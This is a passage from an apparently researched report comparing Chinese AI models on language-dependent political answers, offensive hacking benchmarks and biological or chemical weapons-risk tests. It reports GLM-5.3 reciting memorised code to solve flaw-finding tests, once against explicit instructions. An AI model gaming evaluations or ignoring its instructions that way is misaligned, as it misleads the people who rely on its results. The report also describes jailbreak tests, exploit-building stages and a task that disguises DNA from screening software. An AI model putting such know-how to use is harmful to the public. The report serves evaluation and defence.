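One possible explanation for the differences between languages is training text. A model learns each language largely from what people have written in it, and Chinese text from the mainland has already been censored. The best evidence for this explanation comes from Russian. The fact-checking site StopFake describes an audit that put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin claims. Russian-language sources would explain this pattern, whereas Chinese content rules give DeepSeek no obvious reason to side with Moscow only in Russian. However, seven questions is a very small sample.

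Differences in safety tuning, the later training that teaches a model what to refuse, could explain R1's results better. R1 and V3 learned from the same initial text, yet R1's gap between English and Chinese was about eleven times V3's. Most of R1's gap must therefore have come from something DeepSeek did afterwards. For example, training R1 to reason may have eroded its refusals, and DeepSeek may have repaired them mainly in Chinese. CrowdStrike's results also point to later training. CrowdStrike found the same political bias, often stronger, in the 70-billion-parameter R1, which Meta, not DeepSeek, had initially trained.

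China's content rules could work through either route. Since they cover only services for the Chinese public, a company has most reason to control answers in Chinese. Kimi's scores of 26% in Chinese and almost zero in Spanish and Arabic fit that pattern, but training text could also explain them. The rules can't fully explain caution about China, since American models show some of it too. Liu and colleagues conclude that their experiments can't separate the effects of legal caution, general safety training and training text.

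A tester could investigate why a model's political answers differ between languages by comparing its answers in several languages before and after safety tuning. If the answers already differed before the tuning, the difference came from the training text. This test is possible whenever a developer releases the untuned version of a model along with the finished one.

Researchers could check whether refusals carry over between languages by tuning an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests in Chinese only and then testing it in English. China Unicom has already done some of this work. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes versions of the R1 models that the company's researchers modified for safety and released publicly. They measured the improvement with their Chinese test, so anyone could put the same questions in English to the original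 and modified versions.

The effect of the law is harder to isolate because no two models differ only in the rules their developers face. The nearest substitute would be to compare versions of one company's model from before and after a rule change, on subjects the new rule names and on equally sensitive ones it doesn't.

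## What can the models do in offensive cyber tests?

A model that answers every request about hacking is dangerous only if its answers work, so testers give the model a target and count how often it breaks in. In September 2025, the best DeepSeek model solved 40% of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5. A year later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on part of Google Chrome about as often as Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview.

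### Puzzles, known flaws, exploits and whole networks

Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles come from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a program or website with a deliberate weakness, and contestants submit the flag to prove they broke in. A computer can mark the answers without human judgement. CAISI used a set called Cybench in 2025 and now uses CTF-Archive-Diamond, which it built from puzzles on a training platform at Arizona State University.

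Other tests use flaws from real software. In CVE-Bench, which CAISI ran alongside Cybench, a model attacks web applications through flaws listed in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of software flaws. CyberGym covers 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects, and the model has to trigger each one, usually by making the program crash. A crash falls far short of an attack, and many crashes are of no use to an attacker. The Italian software company noze, in its article *GLM-5.3*, cites the CyberGym paper's finding that human checks of 759 crashes confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

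ExploitBench tests the next step, building an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and its 16 flags are ordered by how far the model gets. At the lowest levels, the model has only reached the faulty code or crashed the engine. At higher levels, it can read and change memory that should be off limits, and at the highest it can run any code it likes (arbitrary code execution). CAISI's score is the share of all flags that the model collects, so a model can score fairly well without ever reaching the highest level. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* describes a similar test, ExploitGym, in which the target is on a remote computer with real security protections switched on.

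Of these tests, cyber ranges most closely resemble a real intrusion. UK AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens.

### The results in order

| Published | Tester | Model | Test | Result | For comparison |
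|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek V3.1 | Cybench | 40% | 74% (GPT-5) |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40% | 74% (GPT-5) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32%, estimated | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench, share of flags | 21% | 57% (Mythos Preview) |
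| July 2026 | UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench, share of flags | 32% | 24% (GLM-5.2) |
| July 2026 | UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench, full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 (average of the best models) |
| July 2026 | UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | "The Last Ones", average progress | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 (best US models) |
| July 2026 | UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | "The Last Ones", complete attacks | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 (best closed models) |
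| August 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | CyberGym | 84.5% | lower (Claude Fable 5) |
| September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Several cyber tests combined | about 4 months behind | US frontier |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's internal exploit test | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
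| October 2026 | Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 multi-stage attack scenarios | 3 completed at least once | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, different set) |
| October 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3 | Exploit development | more than twice GLM-5.2's | GLM-5.2 |

The first scores come from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, reported in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* (2025). According to NIST, DeepSeek trailed furthest in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Three months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking got the same Cybench score as DeepSeek V3.1.

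The 2026 puzzle scores look no better than earlier ones because CAISI switched to harder puzzles, so GLM-5.2's 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is not comparable with V3.1's 40% on Cybench. CAISI uses item response theory to compare models across the two sets of puzzles, and for GLM-5.2 it fitted a separate scale for hacking. On that scale, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier.

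UK AISI reached the same result with different tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports results on 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical job and little security knowledge, and the hardest would normally need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels, and V4 Pro performed about as well as the older Opus 4.5. Agreement between the two institutes is better evidence than either result alone, because a developer that had trained its model on CAISI's public benchmarks would have gained little on UK AISI's tasks.

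Both Chinese models did worse on long attacks. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about as far along as Opus 4.5. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models when it came out. UK AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan.

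The Chinese models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. One Opus attempt cost as much as about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. The lower price helps an attacker little if the model gets stuck at the same place every time, but it helps a great deal if the model occasionally succeeds.

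### Kimi K3 and one success in ten

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at "The Last Ones", and it completed the whole attack once. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

One success in ten attempts shows that the model can do the task but gives little information about how often it will succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0.25% to 44.5%. An attacker would need hundreds of attempts per success on average at the low end of that range, and two or three at the high end.

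The same uncertainty affects the comparison with closed models. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, which overlaps with Kimi K3's range. If the two models were equally good, ten attempts each would produce a split as uneven as six to one about 6% of the time. Average progress is stronger evidence that Kimi K3 was behind, because it also counts how far the nine failed attempts got. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, six steps further than GLM-5.2 and more than eleven short of the best American models.

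Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, or about five flags per flaw if all 16 flags are available for each of the 41 flaws. On the same basis, GLM-5.2 collected about four per flaw and Mythos Preview, in CAISI's earlier test, about nine. None of Kimi K3's flags was for full code execution, so its entire lead over GLM-5.2 came from flags below that level.

Anthropic's *exploit evals* (2026), an earlier account of the benchmark, describes where models tend to stop. All of the models it covers could reach or trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress inside the walled-off area where V8 confines its memory. Of these, only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of that area. GLM-5.3's results matter mainly because they suggest that a Chinese open-weight model has now got out too.

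### GLM-5.3 from five testers

Z.ai published the first scores for GLM-5.3 when it launched the model in August 2026. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. DeepSeek later reported 88.1% for V4.1 Flash on the same benchmark. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, so the higher score doesn't establish that V4.1 Flash is better at hacking overall.

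By contrast, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time on Anthropic's internal exploit benchmark, while V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 never succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware. CyberGym scores are therefore a poor guide to which model can build a working attack. They also come from two developers testing their own models in their own set-ups.

For the main comparison, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers outside Anthropic. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of six or more successes over half the time, so the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview was better or prove that the two were equal.

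The internal benchmark has even smaller numbers. GLM-5.3 gained full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, against a rate of 6% for Mythos Preview, a difference too small to rank the two models. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. A model with a true success rate of 4% would fail all 100 tasks only about once in 60 tries, so GLM-5.3 does seem to have gained an ability that GLM-5.2 lacked.

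Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 directly. In one session, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a working exploit. This took about a day and less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The researchers reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into one attack in eight hours, after 20 minutes of human work, at a cost of $20.40.

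These sessions are closer than any benchmark to how a skilled attacker would use a model. But they don't come with a count of failed attempts, as benchmark results do, so a striking session shows that something is possible but not how often the model succeeds. An expert also chose the target and read the output. Anthropic's commercial interest in the result is another reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

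On 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic published its findings, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released until then. According to Kumari, CAISI put the model about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of its cyber benchmarks, and Anthropic considers its own findings broadly in line with this. Mythos Preview came out in April and GLM-5.3 in August, so the near-tie between them in Anthropic's tests also implies a lag of about four months.

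Irregular tested models on CyScenarioBench, a framework of attacks with several dependent stages, modelled on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once each and did better than any other open-weight model Irregular had tested. In those three, the model moved from one compromised program into internal services, worked across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools.

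American models did far better than GLM-5.3 in Irregular's tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports a score of nine out of ten scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* (2026) reports 12 out of 12 for a closed model. The sets of scenarios differed, so these figures don't give the exact gap, but it would disappear only if GLM-5.3's set was unusually hard.

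Counting scenarios completed "at least once" also makes a score depend on how many attempts the tester allows. A model with a 10% chance of completing a scenario in one attempt has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten. GLM-5.3's score of three out of 13 therefore measures what it can sometimes do. Defenders need to know this because attackers can keep trying, but the score isn't the chance that a given attack succeeds.

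Japan's AI Safety Institute, the last of the five to publish, found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, which matches Z.ai's own claim. The institute does not sell a competing product, and it tested GLM-5.2 first, so it had its own baseline. The improvement over GLM-5.2 is the most widely supported result for GLM-5.3, since Z.ai, Anthropic and the institute all found it in their tests.

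### Why one test gives several scores

GLM-5.2 has at least three published scores on ExploitBench: 21.4% from CAISI, 24% from the joint UK and US assessment, and 24.4% from Z.ai. ExploitBench has 656 flags, so the gap between the lowest and highest scores is about 20 flags, equivalent to one more flag on half of the flaws.

Some of that difference is luck, because a model doesn't do the same thing each time. But if Z.ai's standard error is about the same as CAISI's 0.9 points, chance alone would produce a three-point difference only about once in 50 comparisons, so the set-up probably played a part too. CAISI rebuilt the test in its own system instead of running the benchmark's original software, tuned the agent to behave like the original, and stopped each attempt after 300 messages from the model. A developer can choose other limits, and it usually knows better than an outside tester how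 to get the most from its own model.

CAISI also switched on a setting called AutoNudge, which presumably prompts a model to continue when it stops early. Anthropic treats runs with and without such prompts as separate variants of the benchmark. Across both variants, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. The Center for AI Safety puts the number at 18. Another model on the public scoreboard did so on two flaws, and only with its developer's private agent software.

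Mythos Preview's 56 successes in 410 attempts can't be compared directly with a score of 21 of 41, because the 410 attempts presumably include ten for each flaw. If the successes were spread over about 20 flaws, Mythos Preview would have succeeded on about half of the flaws, in just under three attempts out of ten for each, while succeeding in only 14% of all attempts. The joint assessment's average of 20 of 41 for the best models is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's rate, unless its testers also allowed several attempts or the group included newer models than Mythos Preview.

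These differences limit what Anthropic's near-tie can show. A harder set-up pushes every score towards zero, and two models with low scores look alike even if one is clearly better. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview might have scored further apart under settings in which Mythos Preview succeeded half the time.

Test settings can also hide a model's ability. If Japan's institute had stopped after its faulty first run, it would have reported a much weaker GLM-5.3. UK AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models too, because it didn't tune the agent for each one.

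The security companies Semgrep and Graphistry found that tools can matter more than the choice of model. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that Semgrep tested models on finding a common flaw that lets one user reach another's records. The score combines how many of the real flaws a model found and how many of its reports were right. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, slightly ahead of two configurations of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 puzzles, as many as some closed models, while Claude Opus solved 35 using Graphistry's software. Both companies sell the tools that scored highest. But anyone can build such tools for an open-weight model, so its score without them is a minimum for what a well-equipped attacker could get from it.

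### Answers from memory

If a teacher changes one word in a famous poem and asks the class to find the mistake, a pupil who knows the poem by heart will find it at once, even if he couldn't find a similar mistake in an unfamiliar poem.

Irregular ran into this problem in a test separate from its 13 attack scenarios. It planted flaws in public open-source code, the kind developers use to train models, and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. When it reviewed the records of successful runs, it found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of them. A model that remembers the original code can find the planted flaw by comparing the two versions.

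Remembered code appeared in 80% of the successes, but how many depended on it is unclear. Pogorelec reports that in some runs the code gave the model an early clue, while in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. If eight of ten successful runs included remembered code, anywhere from none to eight of them could have failed without it. An AI agent also did part of Irregular's review and may have missed some cases or counted too many.

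Reciting code from memory did not break this test's rules, but in another test GLM-5.3 did so after its instructions had forbidden it. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is stored in the model's weights. Irregular had seen closed models recite code from memory too, so the problem also affects American models' scores and may not change the ranking.

Memorization probably affects the other benchmarks to different degrees. CyberGym uses known flaws in public projects, so a model may have read about the flaw, the repair or both. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw and the repair at the start, so remembering them is no advantage, but a model could still remember a published exploit for one of the 41 flaws. The attack scenarios in the 3 of 13 result test planning across a network, so recalling a single piece of code helps less.

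Testing models on flaws that never became public would avoid the problem. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (2026), a post by security researchers, describes a private test built from flaws they had found themselves, including one that allowed account takeovers at a major American bank. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, beat Opus 4.6 on the test. The post was a response to an April 2026 memorandum in which the White House argued that models distilled from American ones only appear to match them on select benchmarks.

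Their test is hard to contaminate, provided the flaws stayed private. But it is small, nobody else can check it, and its authors chose the tasks from their own past work. CAISI and UK AISI, using hundreds of tasks between them, both rated the later GLM-5.2 only level with Opus 4.6. The post is still good evidence against the strong form of the memorandum's claim, because a model that had learned only to do well on well-known benchmarks wouldn't have won.

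### How many months behind on hacking

| Estimate by | Models | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | UK AISI's internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" | more than 7 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | just under 7 months |
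| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber tests combined | about 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Several cyber tests combined | about 4 months |
| Barry | Open-weight models, including GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI summarizes its 2026 results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. This slightly understates V4 Pro's lag. On the range, V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old system that was already behind the best of its time, so its lag there must be longer than seven months. UK AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

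The gap in hacking seems shorter than the gap in general ability. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only about four behind on hacking. Z.ai later decided to train GLM-5.3 specifically on finding flaws, which would also tend to shorten the hacking gap.

The estimates also suggest that the gap is longer for whole attacks than for single tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on the range. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but was well behind the best American models in Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Irregular saw GLM-5.3 as following a path that closed models began with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The lag is eight months if GPT-5.2 is the right match and shorter if a later model is. An estimate for hacking as a whole therefore depends on how much of a tester's suite consists of long attacks, which may explain part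 of the difference between CAISI's estimate of four months and Barry's of six to seven.

UK AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 repeated at least part of those gains by the end of August. Since the American models were still improving, the four-month lag may mean that open-weight models are keeping pace without catching up.

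The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Companies with access to the closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before criminals can run a model with the same skills on their own computers. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software between April and September. Somebody then has to write each repair, and every user has to install it, which can easily take longer than four months.

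For attackers, Chinese models may lag behind American ones by less than they do in tests, or not at all. CAISI's comparison for GLM-5.3 included American models that only vetted customers can use, as Kumari notes, and CAISI tests closed models with their filters off. Criminals who can't get past the filters or the vetting can't use a four-month-old American model instead, so GLM-5.3 may be the best hacking model they have ever been able to use.

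### What the simulations leave out

Nobody defends the simulated network in "The Last Ones". A real company of any size has software that watches for unusual behaviour, and often has staff who investigate alerts, cut off machines and change passwords during an intrusion. UK AISI / CAISI explain that a model can set off any number of alarms in the range without penalty. This favours persistent, clumsy attackers. An agent that tries 50 things until one works would do well in the simulation but might be shut out of a real bank's network within an hour.

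A model that succeeds once in ten attempts in the test range may do worse against a real company. A failed attempt in the range costs only the price of the tokens, but in a real network it can also warn the victim, who may close the way in before the next attempt. A real attacker's attempts on one company therefore wouldn't be independent of one another, as Kimi K3's were. A low success rate matters much less to an attacker with a thousand possible victims, since each failure warns only one of them.

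"The Last Ones" also has a guaranteed way through, and the model starts with access to the network. Real intruders have to get in first and may then find nothing to exploit. ExploitBench similarly skips the search for a flaw, which is a large part of the work of attacking up-to-date software.

Other omissions make the models look weaker than they would be in use. In the ranges, a model works alone with a fixed budget and general-purpose agent software, but a criminal group could add its own tools and have a person step in when the model gets stuck. If GLM-5.2 stalls at step 11 because it loses track of a long plan, a moderately skilled person might get it moving again with one sentence. Anthropic's browser session, which took less than an hour of human attention in a day's work, comes closest to testing this kind of help, but the person was a professional researcher.

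Testers could measure the effect of defenders by running the same range a second time with ordinary monitoring software that ends the attempt at the first serious alert. They could then compare the average step reached with and without monitoring. They could also have a novice help the model in some attempts and a professional in others, to see how much skill an attacker still needs.

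## How much could the models help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

Testers can't safely follow a model's weapons advice to see whether it works, so they infer the danger from narrower measurements. Chinese models often outscore human experts on written biology tests and answer most of the sensitive questions testers ask. It is unknown whether they would help someone in a laboratory, because there appears to have been no controlled laboratory trial of a Chinese model.

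### What each kind of test can show

Suppose a company wants to know whether its cookery chatbot can help people who have never baked to make croissants. It would have to give some beginners the chatbot and others a cookbook and a search engine, then compare the results. The difference between the two groups is the chatbot's uplift, meaning how much better people do with it than with the other resources they have. The company could also give the chatbot a baking exam, check whether it refuses to answer questions about butter, or ask it why a batch of dough failed to rise, but none of these tests would measure uplift.

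Tests of biological and chemical risk follow the same order.

| Kind of test | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model has absorbed specialist facts | Whether a user would know what to ask and could act on the answer |
| Refusal tests | How many sensitive requests the model declines | Whether the answers it does give are correct, or better than a web search |
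| Laboratory troubleshooting | The model can diagnose a problem that somebody describes well | Whether a novice would notice the problem, describe it properly and have the skill to fix it |
| Controlled trials | People do better with the model than without it | Whether the same holds for other tasks, other people and newer models |

A model that scores well on one stage of a weapons project may do little to raise the chance of completing it. If a project has ten stages and a person has an 80% chance of getting through each, the chance of finishing is about 11%. A model that makes one of those stages certain raises it only to 13%. But if the person has an 80% chance at nine stages and a 5% chance at the tenth, a model that raises the 5% to 50% makes success ten times as likely. How much a model helps therefore depends on where people would otherwise fail, which can't be learned by testing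 the model alone.

### Anthropic's claim about DeepSeek

The first prominent public claim about Chinese models and biological weapons came from a competitor, Anthropic, which tests whether models will produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcast ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had done worse than basically any other model the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

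"Worst" here describes DeepSeek's safeguards, not its capabilities. Amodei added that he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. He also argued that a model without much power is no concern, whether or not its weights are public. By his reasoning, DeepSeek's lack of refusals was mainly a warning about its future models.

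Amodei gave no data in the interview, which was published on 5 February as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025). He didn't identify the version of DeepSeek's model, the number of questions or the models that Anthropic compared it with, or say whether anyone had checked the answers. Much of the interview was about his argument that the United States should limit chip exports to China.

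Anthropic disclosed a little more seven months later, after a member of Congress asked Jack Clark, its head of policy, about its DeepSeek tests. She said in her question that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, replied that Anthropic had tested R1-0528 and Claude 4 models on 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that specialists had rated as "concerning". R1-0528 refused 4 of them, and the Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

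If R1-0528 and the less strict Claude model were equally likely to refuse, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But Claude also answered about half the questions, so "consistently refuse" overstates how often it refuses. Clark didn't say whether Claude's filters were on, or whether any model's answers were right.

Clark also wrote that DeepSeek's R1 models didn't have capabilities that would create materially new national security risks. He said R1-0528 did about as well as the original R1 on Anthropic's biodefence tests, but gave no scores. Anthropic's account was therefore that the 2025 models would try to help but weren't capable enough to add much danger.

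### Who answers sensitive questions

CAISI ran the main government test in July 2026, on GLM-5.2. With or without jailbreaks, the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, as they did on cyber requests.

The benchmark scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so wrong answers could score as high as right ones, as on the cyber test. CAISI keeps the questions private and published the rates only as charts. Only the American models had filters, as in CAISI's other refusal tests. CAISI did not test whether GLM-5.2 had the specialist knowledge to answer well.

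SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relied on a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. This may be the same pattern CAISI found in hacking, where the model's refusals depended on whether the request stated a harmful purpose.

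The broadest comparison is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. It compares the company's new model, Beam, with twelve others, including recent versions of Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen. Reflection has an interest in the results because high scores for rival models support its decision to release Beam. It rates Beam's biological risk as limited partly because comparable models are already available.

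Reflection used BioTIER, a benchmark from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Massachusetts. The benchmark contains 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. Every other model refused 35.9% or fewer, including all the Chinese models and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, so low refusal rates in biology aren't limited to Chinese models.

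About a third of the high-risk set, 149 requests, concerns legitimate research that somebody could exploit, and a working scientist might reasonably want answers to those. However, strictness had little effect on answers to harmless requests in this test. Beam answered 97.2% of them, and the other models answered between 97.7% and 100%.

One flaw in the test is that three of the models being tested, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, also decided by majority vote whether each reply was a refusal. Classifying refusals is fairly easy, so this probably didn't change the models' ranking much, but human checks on a sample would have made the scores more reliable.

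### Laboratory questions and human experts

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), also from SecureBio, covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model scores only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000.

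Reflection ran this test and three others from SecureBio. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory work, World-Class Biology covers advanced research problems, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. SecureBio supplied the expert scores for comparison.

| Test | Human experts | Best Chinese score | Other Chinese scores | Beam |
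|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | DeepSeek V4 Pro 52%; Kimi K3 and K2.6 50.5% | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | GLM-5.2, 60.7% | Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max 60% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | Qwen 3.8 Max 59%; DeepSeek V4 Flash 47.7% | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | Qwen 3.8 Max 43.4%; DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.2%; GLM-5.3 37.5% | 37.9% |

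All the Chinese models beat the experts by a wide margin, and on VCT they scored more than twice as high. The ranking among the models is much less meaningful, because Reflection used only the 107 VCT questions that need no images, and the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 is about six questions.

Models that had memorised the answers would also score well, but memorisation is unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's score on the pathogen test. On 9 July 2026, SecureBio released the version of the test that Reflection used. This was more than three weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so the model could have seen those questions in training only if they had circulated earlier.

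The scores still don't mean that GLM-5.2 is a better virologist than the experts. Virologists spend little of their time answering questions about rare problems from memory, and the experts' low scores partly reflect how obscure the questions are. The test also gives the model a clear description of what went wrong, whereas a novice would have to notice the problem and know which details matter. Reflection left out VCT's other 172 questions, which depend on images, although someone stuck in a laboratory would often need help interpreting what they see.

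Reflection's comparison also leaves out the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it can't show how far Chinese models trail the American frontier in biology.

### Biology tasks on a computer

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for two older Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5. In this SecureBio benchmark, an agent uses software tools to complete three practical tasks. It designs DNA that a commercial supplier could make, tries to disguise a sequence from the software that suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous material, and writes code to run a laboratory robot.

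The researchers also paid biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience to attempt the tasks, allowing them up to five hours per task. The table shows average scores, which include partial credit and exclude attempts that a model refused.

| | DNA design | Evading screening | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
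| GPT-5.4 | 91% | Refused every attempt | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, but refused 58% of attempts | Refused every attempt | 90% |
| Human experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |

Both Chinese models beat the average expert on all three tasks but trailed Gemini on each. They almost never refused the most sensitive task, evading screening. The researchers had written that task to hide its purpose, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it. Gemini, a closed American model, refused nothing and got the highest score, so it would have been the most useful of these models to someone seeking such help. However, Google can monitor Gemini's users and cut them off.

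The human scores are probably too low. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, and they had to write code for work that a biologist would normally do with a dedicated design tool. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that some experts made coding errors.

Reflection later ran two of the tasks on newer models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed every attempt that counted at DNA design. Kimi K3 had the highest average score on evading screening, 46.2%. That is not evidence of progress since K2.5's 44%, because Reflection scored the task differently, using the same jury of three models. Neither team ordered any DNA in these tests, so the scores measure what got past the screening software, not what a real supplier would have shipped.

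ABC-Bench includes one demonstration in a real laboratory. An OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote instructions for a robot that assembled harmless DNA from a commercial kit, and the result was correct in all three experiments. A person set up the equipment and passed error messages back to the model. This is evidence that a model's skill at computer tasks can carry over to lab work when a robot does the handling. The researchers didn't repeat the demonstration with a Chinese model.

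### Chemical weapons

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. Apart from ratings by Chinese groups, the only recent scores for several Chinese models on a dedicated test appear to be Reflection's, from the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). That part has 408 public multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons and leaves out the most sensitive information.

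GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.2 77.5% and Kimi K3 77.0%, the three highest results among the 13 models. Beam scored 62.4% and the weakest model 58.6%. Someone guessing would get 25%. Reflection gives no score for human chemists, so these figures don't show whether the models know more than a specialist, or even a good student with a textbook.

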